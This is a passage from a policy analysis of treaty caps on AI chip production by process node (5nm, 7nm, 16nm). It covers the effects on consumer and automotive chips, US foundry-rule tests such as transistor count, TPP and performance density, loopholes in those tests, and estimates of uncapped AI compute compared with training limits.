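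No process-node line would have covered Nexperia's parts, which use technology much older than 28nm. A similar dispute could still arise under a treaty, because the owner of an uncapped plant could withhold ordinary chips to put pressure on the other parties. China's growing share of mature-node capacity would make this threat more credible. A drafter who leaves 28nm uncapped to protect ordinary products should also consider what happens if a member state restricts exports of the chips they need.

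### The memory squeeze of 2026

The current memory shortage is the closest precedent for a process-wide cap, because AI buyers are outbidding everyone else for a limited supply. Memory makers have moved capacity to AI products, and the price of ordinary memory has risen sharply. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that phone shipments fell 20% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Only Apple and Samsung gained market share.

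IDC forecasts that phone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It also expects the average phone price to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes a similar forecast for computers.

The phone figures imply annual sales of about 1.27 billion in 2025 and 1.09 billion in 2026, with 2027 sales about 315 million below the 2025 level. Spending would hardly change between 2026 and 2027, rising from roughly $640 billion to $650 billion, but buyers would get 13% fewer phones. Revenue statistics would therefore not show most of the harm, which falls on people who can no longer afford a phone or who keep an old one for longer. Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market,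 so the price of any given phone may rise by less.

Memory shortages hurt buyers of cheap phones most because memory makes up more of these phones' cost. Killian (2026), in *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*, reports that memory accounts for up to 64% of the cost of the cheaper models, and that analysts expected sales of those models to fall by 22%. A cap on 5nm would probably hurt these buyers less, since cheap phones can use processors made on 12nm or 7nm. It would affect premium phones first, while a cap at 16nm would affect both premium and cheap phones.

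The shortage has also reduced demand for parts that are not scarce. Phone-processor shipments will fall by nearly 20% in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026). *Memory costs slash low-end phone output and pressure PA shipments* (Liu, 2026) describes the same effect on power amplifiers, which boost a phone's radio signal. If a cap held back 5nm phone processors, makers of display drivers and sensors would lose orders in the same way, even though those parts use uncapped processes of 28nm and older.

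Every phone and computer needs memory, and designers can't replace it, but they can often use an older or smaller processor. A modest cap on 5nm logic should therefore cause a smaller fall in sales than the memory shortage, provided that the uncapped nodes have spare capacity.

### A 10% cut at 16/12nm and at 5nm

A worked example shows how much the effect of the same percentage cut can differ between two processes. It divides TSMC's 2025 revenue from each process by CSET's wafer price to estimate the number of wafers, then removes 10% of them. Both estimates are probably too high, because prices have risen since 2020 and some of TSMC's revenue comes from packaging and masks. TSMC's 16/12nm figure also includes a little 20nm production.

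| | 10% cut at 16/12nm | 10% cut at 5nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers lost per year | 215,000 | 260,000 |
| Revenue lost by TSMC | $0.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Equivalent in ordinary chips | 255 million chips of 50mm² | 150 million phone processors of 100mm² |
| Equivalent in large AI dies | 9 million the size of a V100 | 11 million the size of an H100 |
| Most exposed products | Car radar, wireless equipment, industrial controls | Phones, PCs, servers |
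| Most exposed countries | Germany, Japan, China, Taiwan | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |

The choice of exposed countries is a judgement based on where fabs and their customers are. TSMC earns 75% of its revenue from companies headquartered in North America, but it doesn't publish this split by node. Germany and Japan are exposed at 16/12nm because of TSMC's new plants in Dresden and Kumamoto. South Korea is exposed at 5nm through Samsung's phones and memory, even if the cut applies only to TSMC.

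TSMC would lose five times as much revenue from the cut at 5nm as from the cut at 16/12nm, but its revenue is a poor measure of what buyers would lose. If the whole 5nm cut fell on phones and each missing processor meant one missing phone, consumers would go without 150 million phones, worth about $87 billion at an average price of $585. If just 1% of the missing 16/12nm chips, worth less than $10 million to TSMC, were car parts with no substitute, and each one kept a car from being built, carmakers would build about 2.6 million fewer vehicles and lose about $70 billion, going by the AlixPartners figures.

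Neither extreme is likely. A carmaker that would lose $27,000 for lack of a $10 chip would pay far more than $10 for it, so with open bidding very few cars should go unbuilt. Carmakers did halt production in 2021, because fabs had already committed their capacity and there were often several contracts between a carmaker and the fab. The 16/12nm cut is more dangerous than the 5nm cut if it comes suddenly or if regulators divide wafers according to past orders. With long notice and a right to resell allocations, the 5nm cut would probably cost consumers more.

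The example covers a single process, but a line also caps every finer one. *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%* (杨, 2026) reports that 5nm, 3nm and 2nm provided 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% cut across all three would cost TSMC about $3.2 billion a quarter. Moving the line from 5nm to 16nm would add the losses at 7nm and 16/12nm.

### Whether a cap on AI chips alone would lower prices

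Supporters of an AI-chip cap can reply that most of these costs would instead be benefits. If AI designers could buy fewer wafers, fabs would have more left for everyone else. A cap that prevented the production of 5 million H100-sized dies each year would free about 115,000 5nm wafers, enough for some 66 million phone processors.

Phone makers would benefit more from the memory. Each H100 carries 80GB of HBM, and the memory maker Micron has said HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same number of bits. Making one fewer H100 would free enough capacity for about 240GB of ordinary memory, or 30 phones with 8GB each. Making 5 million fewer would free enough for 150 million phones, nearly half of the fall that IDC forecasts between 2025 and 2027. Newer AI chips carry more memory than the H100, so the effect per chip should be larger now. The benefit would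 take time, because memory makers would have to switch production lines back.

Buyers of mature-node chips could also gain from a cap. Gasgoo reports that AI servers have increased demand for power-management chips, and that SMIC has moved capacity to products in short supply. SMIC's revenue from computers and tablets and its revenue from industrial and car chips each rose by nearly 40% in a single quarter. If a cap led to fewer AI servers, demand for power-management chips would fall, and carmakers would face less competition for the same production lines.

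The benefit could shrink over time. TrendForce links TSMC's current 3nm expansion to orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Without those customers, TSMC might not build the next expansion, and phone makers would have to pay for more of any that it did build. Existing fabs would keep running, so prices could well fall for the first few years and then return to about where they would have been without the cap.

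More seriously, a node line may only move AI demand to the best uncapped node, where makers of ordinary products already compete for capacity. The table shows what it would take to replace those 5 million H100s, using the earlier estimates at 70% yield.

| Line at | Replacement chip | Wafers needed per year | Share of TSMC's estimated output on that process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | A100 (7nm) | 370,000 | 20% |
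| 7nm | V100 (12nm) | 910,000 | 42% |
| 16nm | Custom 28nm chip | 5 million | – |

With a line at 7nm, replacing all 5 million chips would take four times as many 12nm wafers as the 10% cut in the worked example would remove. A cap meant to spare ordinary products could cause a worse shortage of car radar and wireless chips than a process-wide cut would. Better designs, such as Groq's 14nm chip, would reduce the number of wafers needed, and high costs and scarce memory would stop designers from replacing every chip. But even a quarter of those 12nm wafers would exceed the 10% cut. The A100s and V100s would also keep using HBM, so less memory would return to phones.

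An AI-chip cap is therefore most likely to lower prices if it reduces the total number of AI chips made on old and new processes. If it covers only the newest processes, premium phones and PCs would probably get cheaper, but buyers using the best uncapped process could pay more.

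## Adding chip-level tests to spare ordinary products

A cap that counts only AI chips can use two tests. The process node determines which fabs inspectors watch, and a test on each chip determines whether it counts toward the cap. With a line at 16nm, inspectors would visit the fabs that make car radar chips, but the cap would not limit how many radar chips those fabs could make.

### The US foundry rule

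The United States already regulates foundries in roughly this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule, is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through intermediaries that misdescribe the design. Before the rule, the Bureau told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and warned that a customer could order dies just under that threshold and have another company combine them in one package.

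The rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips from processes at 16/14nm or below, and any with non-planar transistors. A fab or packaging company that wants to export one must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. As first published, the rule gave the company three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or "authorized" designer provides a datasheet or statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits.
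- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The count includes the transistors on every die in the package that uses a covered process. A fab can estimate it by multiplying each die's area by the highest density the process allows. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the fab can count the transistors in the design file instead. Nvidia's A40, for example, has a 628mm² die made on Samsung's 8nm process. At 55 to 60 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate is 35 to 38 billion, which is over the limit, but the chip actually has 28.3 billion.

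The Bureau chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which node it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Performance is harder to judge from a design file, and a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the file.

The text also contains two mistakes that a treaty drafter should avoid copying. The higher limits for packages without HBM skip 2028. Under one paragraph, fabs must presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are AI chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "exceeding" in its own explanation. The Bureau reprinted both passages in a correction a month later.

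### Changes since January 2025

Authorized designers are companies that are based in Taiwan or a listed partner country, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to report through the foundry. They were also supposed to apply for full approval by April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer that has applied keeps its authorized status for only 180 days from its application.

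The presumption is still in force, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows the ways to overcome it for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The rule also formally replaces a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips with one for a list of countries.

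The US government sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The exemptions seem to have been the weak part of the rule, and firms would have more reason to exploit them under a cap, because every exempt AI chip would be worth more.

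### Three chips under the transistor limit

A phone processor passes easily, because a 100mm² die on TSMC's 5nm process can hold at most 13.8 billion transistors. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek are approved designers, so a datasheet from them is also enough. Xiaomi is based in China and can't be approved. Under the 2025 text it could still have TSMC package the chip and attest to the transistor count, but companies in its position are the most exposed to the November change.

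A large server processor fails the transistor test. With 800mm² of 5nm silicon, it is estimated to have 110 billion transistors, nearly three times even the 2029 limit. AMD and Intel avoid the problem because both are approved designers, so for big ordinary chips the rule depends on trusting the designer. The original lists contained 33 designers and 24 packaging companies, and companies based in China were not eligible for either. A treaty that included China would need inspectors to check the chips instead.

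A 14nm AI chip can pass the transistor-count test. At the density that SemiWiki's curve implies for 14nm, Groq's 725mm² processor would hold about 28 billion transistors. Its packaging company could truthfully attest to fewer than 30 billion, even though the chip exceeds the US performance limits. A 14nm die of that density would fail only if it were larger than about 780mm², which is close to the largest that lithography machines can print.

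The gap is just as serious at 7nm. A designer could shrink Nvidia's A100 to 55% of its size and stay just under 30 billion transistors. At a 70% yield, a wafer of these smaller chips would supply about 15 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a wafer of full A100s. A cap that exempted every chip below 30 billion transistors would therefore barely limit AI compute, while a much lower threshold would catch premium phone processors. A transistor count can quickly clear small chips, but a cap also has to test what the transistors do.

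### Total processing performance

The main US performance measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the inputs. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts. Groq's chip scores 188 × 16 = 3,008 with 16-bit numbers and 750 × 8 = 6,000 with 8-bit integers, so its TPP is 6,000.

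A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the stricter US controls whatever its size. This rule covers the A100 but not a chip just below the limit, and designers do build to such limits. Nvidia gave the H20, a chip for China, a TPP of 2,368 when one of the thresholds was 2,400.

A designer could also understate the chip's speed, because the US rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. A chip that reaches a TPP of 2,400 at 1.8GHz could be sold as a 1.19GHz part with a TPP of under 1,600, and its owner could later unlock the higher speed with software. Inspectors would do better to count the multipliers in the layout and test sample chips at the highest speed they can sustain.

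### Performance density

Performance density is meant to catch fast chips that designers have made smaller to stay under the TPP limit:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The applicable area includes every logic die on a non-planar process. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip limits, a density of 5.92 or more has triggered the stricter controls if the TPP is at least 1,600. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has this density at 811mm², close to the size of an A100. The shrunken A100 would have a TPP of about 2,760, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0.

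A second, lighter set of controls covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The table applies both sets to chips intended for data centres, with the phone processor included for comparison. The phone and server figures are illustrative and assume a phone chip that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a 128-core server chip at 2GHz whose cores each do 256 such operations per cycle, or 2,048 with matrix units.

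| Chip | TPP | Performance density | US performance controls | Under 30 billion transistors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (5nm, 100mm²) | 320 | 3.2 | None | Yes |
| Server processor (5nm, 800mm²) | 520 | 0.7 | None | No |
| The same with matrix units | 4,200 | 5.2 | Lighter | No |
| V100 (12nm) | 2,000 | 2.5 | None | Yes |
| A40 (8nm) | 2,400 | 3.8 | Lighter | Yes |
| Groq (14nm) | 6,000 | 8.3 | Stricter | Yes |
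| A100 (7nm) | 4,992 | 6.0 | Stricter | No |
| H100 (5nm class) | 15,840 | 19.5 | Stricter | No |

A drafter might move the line from 7nm to 16nm to stop fabs from making chips like the V100, but borrowing these US limits would then exempt it. A flat TPP limit of 1,600, with no density condition, would cover the V100 and still be well above what phones reach. It would also cover server processors with matrix units and probably some game consoles and graphics cards. Those products would need individual exemptions or a share of the quota.

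Designers can also easily lower a chip's density by adding another die to the package. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a 400mm² die has a density of 10. Adding a 300mm² die made on a 16nm FinFET process would lower the density to 5.7 and cost about $20 at CSET's 2020 wafer price. A treaty could prevent this by counting only the area of the dies that do the arithmetic. It would also need a different definition of area for planar chips, because a chip made entirely on 28nm has no applicable area under the US formula.

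### Attached memory

HBM is a useful second signal because it doesn't depend on the processor's speed. An HBM test would catch the V100, which the US performance limits miss, and chips like the H20, whose modest arithmetic speed and fast memory make them well suited to running models. But some scientific processors and programmable chips also use HBM, so finding it should prompt a closer look at a chip rather than automatically count the chip against the quota.

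The US rules identify HBM by its speed for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

The US control on memory measures bandwidth per unit of package area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre qualifies, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. This is better than a test based on the name, which would miss Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000. That chip has no HBM, but it reads its stacked DRAM at 6.4 terabytes per second, so its density would be 3.2 even if the package measured 2,000mm². The US control excludes packages whose main function is processing, so a treaty would have to borrow the measurement without that exclusion.

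Designers can avoid the memory test by using slower graphics memory, as the A40 does, or by relying on SRAM, as Groq does. They could also ship the processor without memory and have it added elsewhere. An inspector at the fab can detect this last method, because a die designed for HBM needs a large, recognisable interface. Such a die could count toward the cap unless the packaging company shows that it went into a product without fast memory.

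### Design purpose

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 escape both sets of US controls if they weren't designed or marketed for data centres. This purpose test mainly spares gaming graphics cards. It is the weakest test for a cap, because buyers can put gaming cards in servers and sellers can change the marketing without changing the chip. Under the foundry rule, a fab can't simply accept a customer's word about purpose, because the presumption covers data-centre use as well as performance.

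A chip's intended purpose can still help decide borderline cases if physical evidence supports it. A car processor that has passed automotive reliability tests, lacks fast links to other processors and goes to a carmaker is a poor candidate for an AI cluster. A treaty could exempt a fixed number of units of such a design, so that a sudden tenfold rise in orders would prompt another inspection.

### Many small dies

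A designer could avoid a chip-level test by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Cutting an H100 into ten equal dies would give each an area of about 81mm² and a TPP of 1,584. That is just under the 1,600 threshold, so none of them would be controlled separately, despite their high density. If a packaging company joined them in one package, the US formula would add up their processing units, bringing the total TPP back to 15,840. If it put them in ten packages on one circuit board, each would still count as a separate chip.

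Ten packages would work less well than one H100, because data moves more slowly between packages and each one needs its own memory. But splitting the chip might still be worthwhile under a cap. Measuring the quota in total TPP instead of in chips would remove the incentive to split a design into packages that stay above the floor, but the drafter would need another signal to identify packages that fall below it.

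The November 2026 rule adds up performance across a data centre, which makes its threshold harder to avoid by splitting chips. It requires a licence when a facility will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China and certain other countries. A similar limit on each designer's annual orders would not work alone, because it would also cover phone processors. Fifty million of the phone processors above would have a combined TPP of 16 billion, as much as a million H100s, but nobody could readily turn them into a cluster. The order limit should therefore apply only to small chips with fast links for joining them, which phone processors do not need.

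### Whether the node line is still needed

If these tests work, one could argue that a treaty should drop the node line. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 is equally useful to an AI developer whether it is made on a 5nm or a 14nm process, but a line at 7nm would not cover the 14nm chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap without a node line.

The argument is right about which chips should count, but it is much weaker when applied to inspections. Inspectors have to find chips before they can test them, and a line at 16nm narrows the search from more than 1,600 chip plants to about 24 logic sites. Without that line, inspectors would have to either visit far more plants or rely on makers to declare their own AI chips, which makers would have a strong reason not to do. Inspectors can also check the node on an unfinished wafer, before anyone can measure the chip's speed.

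A treaty can largely meet the objection by applying the performance test to chips made at any node and limiting routine inspections to fabs inside the line. A 28nm AI chip above the TPP limit would then fall under the cap if anyone found it. Missing some of these chips would do limited damage because 28nm wafers supply so little AI compute.

### A wide line for inspection and a narrower one for the cap

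The alternative to a single line is a wide line at 16nm for inspections and a narrower boundary for the cap. That boundary could be a smaller node, such as 7nm, or a chip-level limit applied to everything within the 16nm line.

With an inner line at 7nm, inspectors would cover about six more sites than under a single 7nm line. They would see a 14nm fab's machines and records before the fab made the fairly easy move to 7nm, and they would learn how many 14nm AI chips exist. But those chips would not count toward the cap, so makers could produce the DF1000 and Groq's processor without limit.

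A chip-level limit inside the wide line would count both products and still spare car radar and phone processors. This looks like the better version, but it would work only as well as its tests. Inspectors would need access to designs that companies guard closely, and every exemption would lead to disputes about the next product. If the parties couldn't agree on that access, they could reasonably start with an inner line at 7nm and add the chip-level limit later.

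The wide line also places more obligations on Germany and Japan. The paperwork should not be a serious obstacle. For the foundry rule, the Bureau expected 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, and estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes each, which seems optimistic, but even many times that would be little work for this industry. Letting foreign inspectors see customers' designs would probably be harder to accept, so plants that make no chips above the TPP limit could have lighter inspections that cover only tools, wafer counts and a sample of masks.

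The foundry rule is the closest evidence that such a design can operate, because it also uses 16/14nm to trigger checks and performance to decide which chips to control. It is only partial evidence for a treaty, because the US government could leave out companies it distrusted and could change the exemptions alone when companies found ways around them. A treaty body would need the power to adjust its chip-level limits quickly, without letting one member use that power to exempt its own products.

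## Comparing lines at 5nm, 7nm and 16nm

Whatever tests a cap applies to chips made inside its line, fabs outside the line can still make AI chips. The compute they could add in a year is the smallest of four numbers:

- wafers diverted to AI chips × H100-equivalents per wafer
- memory stacks available ÷ stacks needed per H100-equivalent
- chips that packaging plants can finish × H100-equivalents per chip
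- electricity available ÷ electricity needed per H100-equivalent

The wafer number is the one that the choice of line affects most directly. The other three can hold the total well below it.

### What 10,000 wafers a month would supply

Suppose that uncapped fabs give AI chips 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. This is slightly less than Huawei's AI chips need in 2026, so it is a modest amount for a determined country. At the 70% yield used earlier, the annual output would be:

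| Chip | Process | H100-equivalents per wafer | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom 28nm chip (modelled) | 28nm | 1.0 | 0.12 million |
| V100 | 12nm | 5.5 | 0.66 million |
| A100 | 7nm | 14 | 1.6 million |
| G7 or G5 (simulated) | 12nm | 26 | 3.1 million |

If the simulated 12nm design worked as claimed, it would supply almost five times as much as the V100 from the same number of wafers. Moving from the V100 to the A100, a full change of node, gives only 2.5 times as much. So for a line at 7nm, the quality of future 12nm designs is a bigger uncertainty than the node itself.

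A treaty could try to hold designers near the V100's figure. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement lists more efficient AI chips and new methods of making them among the research that member states would restrict. That would help, but a chip design team needs only offices and computers, so inspectors would find design teams much harder to monitor than fabs.

### Low, middle and high cases

The next table assumes fabs divert the same number of wafers under each line, so the differences come from the line and the chips. The low case uses old Nvidia designs at 50% yield. The middle case uses 70% yield and, at 28nm, the better custom chip. The high case uses the best performance that real products or a cautious estimate support.

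| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Line at 5nm (7nm chips) | 1.2 million | 6.6 million | 30 million |
| Line at 7nm (14/12nm chips) | 0.47 million | 2.6 million | 12 million |
| Line at 16nm (28nm chips) | 0.02 million | 0.48 million | 1.2 million |

All totals are in H100-equivalents per year. In the high case for the 5nm line, Nvidia builds something like the H100 on 7nm, at 25 H100-equivalents per wafer. In the high case for the 7nm line, every wafer matches Groq's 14nm chip, at 9.7 H100-equivalents. The 7nm assumption is generous for training, because Groq's chip has so little memory.

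The wafer numbers are plausible for every line. Diverting 100,000 wafers a month would take about half of the world's estimated 7nm-class capacity, or a little over half of TSMC's estimated output at 16/12nm. Capacity at 28nm is larger, so the last row could be too low. If all four of the big Chinese mature-node projects made only custom AI chips, their 170,000 wafers a month would supply about 2 million H100-equivalents a year.

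The simulated 12nm design would raise the high case for a line at 7nm from 12 million to 31 million, about the same as for a line at 5nm. But designers could apply the same ideas to 7nm chips and gain more, so a line at 5nm would still leave more compute uncapped.

In the middle case, moving the line from 5nm to 7nm removes 4 million H100-equivalents a year. Moving it on to 16nm removes another 2 million, which is more than 80% of what was left after the first move.

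### Memory, packaging and power

High-bandwidth memory would limit China's chip production long before wafers did. With the 2 million stacks that SemiAnalysis forecast for Chinese production in 2026, China could build A100-class chips worth 126,000 H100-equivalents, or V100-class chips worth 63,000. Both are less than a seventh of the low case. *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million processor dies made in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of memory. At two dies per chip, at least 60% of those 1.5 million dies would have to wait for memory.

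Stockpiled memory has eased this limit. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei would ship about half a million a year, roughly half of the low case for a line at 5nm.

The rest of the world has far more memory. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, four-fifths of them from its Blackwell generation. Most Blackwell chips have eight memory stacks and the others have about six, for a total of around 34 million. Two Blackwell stacks hold more data than all five on the original A100 and transfer it faster. If makers outside the cap got all 34 million stacks and used two per chip, they could build A100-class chips worth 5.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the middle case for a line at 5nm.

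Packaging would probably limit production more than wafer supply at first. In the middle case, 40,000 wafers a month would yield 21 million A100s or V100s a year. A Blackwell chip usually contains two dies, so Nvidia's 2025 output required packaging about 8 million dies. With all of that packaging capacity, makers could finish A100s equivalent to 2.6 million H100s, or V100s equivalent to 1 million. These look like better estimates than the middle cases for the first year or two of a cap, but packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs.

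Electricity would slow the larger cases without ruling them out. One year's middle-case output would need about 18 gigawatts with A100s, 13 with V100s and 7 with the custom 28nm chips. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips in its database would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. That figure leaves out servers, cooling and networks, which according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* roughly double a data centre's power needs. At 28nm, each H100-equivalent uses about ten times as much electricity as an H100.

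Memory and packaging limits matter most to a country working alone. If the companies that now supply Nvidia could sell to chipmakers outside the cap, these limits would hold production back for perhaps only a couple of years. A treaty that relies on memory to limit production therefore has to control memory directly.

### Against the world's output of AI chips

World sales of AI chips were roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. This follows from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that cumulative sales tripled that year to about 20 million. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that held, 2026 sales would be about 33 million. Recent figures fit this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone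 reached 2 million in the third quarter.

| Line at | Low case, share of 2026 sales | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | 4% | 20% | 91% |
| 7nm | 1% | 8% | 35% |
| 16nm | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The shares are approximate, because Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and the wafer estimates use 16-bit speed. For most chips the ratio to an H100 hardly changes, but the V100 has no fast 8-bit mode, so it would count for only about half as much under Epoch AI's method. Peak speed may also overstate how useful old chips are. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute grew 2.6 times, because newer systems also have better memory and faster links between chips. Designers could add much of that to a 12nm chip, though not to V100s as Nvidia sold them.

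A small share of world output can still be a lot for one developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading companies were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

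A year of V100-class output from 10,000 wafers a month would slightly exceed SpaceXAI's whole fleet. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. A government that used all its compute for research could therefore match OpenAI's 2025 research effort with under 0.9 million H100-equivalents. That is a third of one year's middle-case output under a line at 7nm. Under a line at 16nm, producing that much compute would take almost two years.

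The comparison with 2025 becomes less alarming each year that the leading producers keep growing, but more alarming if a cap stops their growth. This is a difficulty for a strict cap, because the more it limits the main producers, the more valuable the remaining uncapped production becomes to anyone who can collect it.

### Against limits on training

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². These limits are low compared with existing training runs. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4.

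With all of its chips in one network and running at 50% of peak speed, a year of V100-class output from 10,000 wafers a month would perform

660,000 × 990 trillion × 0.5 = 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second

It would pass MIRI's limit in 51 minutes. In about 18 days it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4.

Connecting more than 5 million V100s for one training run would be impractical. Epoch AI reported that the largest data centre had reached 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026, and projected 1.1 million for a different site by July, but those sites need only a few hundred thousand chips because each is much more powerful. Even if the extra communication between V100s cut utilisation from 50% to 10%, the run would still pass MIRI's limit in a little over four hours and reach Grok 4's level in three months.

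The largest known run is also a weak guide to the largest actual run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives an estimate of around 10²⁷ operations for each of two leading 2026 models, assuming that each developer used about 300 megawatts of chips for three months. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one of them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that researchers have estimates for almost none of the past year's leading models, and that their estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30.

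The number of wafers that a run requires does not depend on guesses about total production. One H100-equivalent at 50% of peak performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year, which gives the following requirements for a run that takes a year:

| Size of run | H100-equivalents | 7nm wafers (A100) | 12nm wafers (V100) | 28nm wafers (custom chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | 64 | 5 | 12 | 64 |
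| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 32,000 | 2,300 | 5,800 | 32,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (guess for 2026) | 83,000 | 6,100 | 15,000 | 83,000 |

A 28nm fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month starts 64 in about five hours. A cluster built with the chips from those 64 wafers would draw around a megawatt, as much as a large office building. A line at 5nm, 7nm or 16nm can't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and a line at 28nm would leave the same problem at 40nm.

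Existing chips also make enforcement harder. If 2026 sales match the estimate above, there will be about 53 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of the year, and a production cap affects none of them. MIRI's draft therefore focuses mainly on data centres. An unmonitored cluster at the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would need four years at 50% of peak performance to reach 10²⁴ operations.

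A line can still slow a race by slowing growth in the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can't keep that up unless the chip supply also grows quickly. Not counting whatever the quota allowed, the middle case would add about 12% to a world stock of 53 million in a year with a line at 5nm, 5% at 7nm and 1% at 16nm. Without a cap, the stock would more than double.

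Better algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap, but an extra year or two at the frontier could be worth having. A treaty can pursue that aim even if some chip production evades the line, whereas a limit on individual training runs fails as soon as one cluster goes undetected.

### The three lines side by side

The table brings together the estimates for each line. The compute figures are the wafer-based cases, before any shortage of memory or packaging.

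| | Line at 5nm | Line at 7nm | Line at 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute left free per year (H100-equivalents) | 1.2 to 30 million, middle 6.6 million | 0.47 to 12 million, middle 2.6 million | 0.02 to 1.2 million, middle 0.48 million |
| Logic fab sites to inspect | About 11, none in China | About 18 | About 24 |
| Ease of conversion | Hard for SMIC, easy for TSMC, with little gain from low-yield chips | Easiest, since 14nm fabs already make FinFETs | Needs a new transistor type, but brings the largest gain |
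| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue under a process-wide cap | 60% | 74% | 81% |
| Ordinary products at risk under a process-wide cap | Premium phones, PCs, servers | Also consoles, mid-range phones, car computers | Also car radar, wireless and network chips |
| Products that AI chips could crowd out under an AI-chip cap | 7nm products | 12nm products, including car radar | 28nm products |
| Likely objectors | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | China, and the same three | China more strongly, plus Germany and Japan |

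The objections differ in number and strength. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, it would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. He is arguing for export controls, and his case is stronger if Huawei looks weak, but Voronoi's figures for late 2025 are similar, with Huawei shipping about 3% of the total. So the immediate danger of a 5nm line for the United States is more that Nvidia would stop growing while Chinese chipmakers kept growing than that they would overtake Nvidia.

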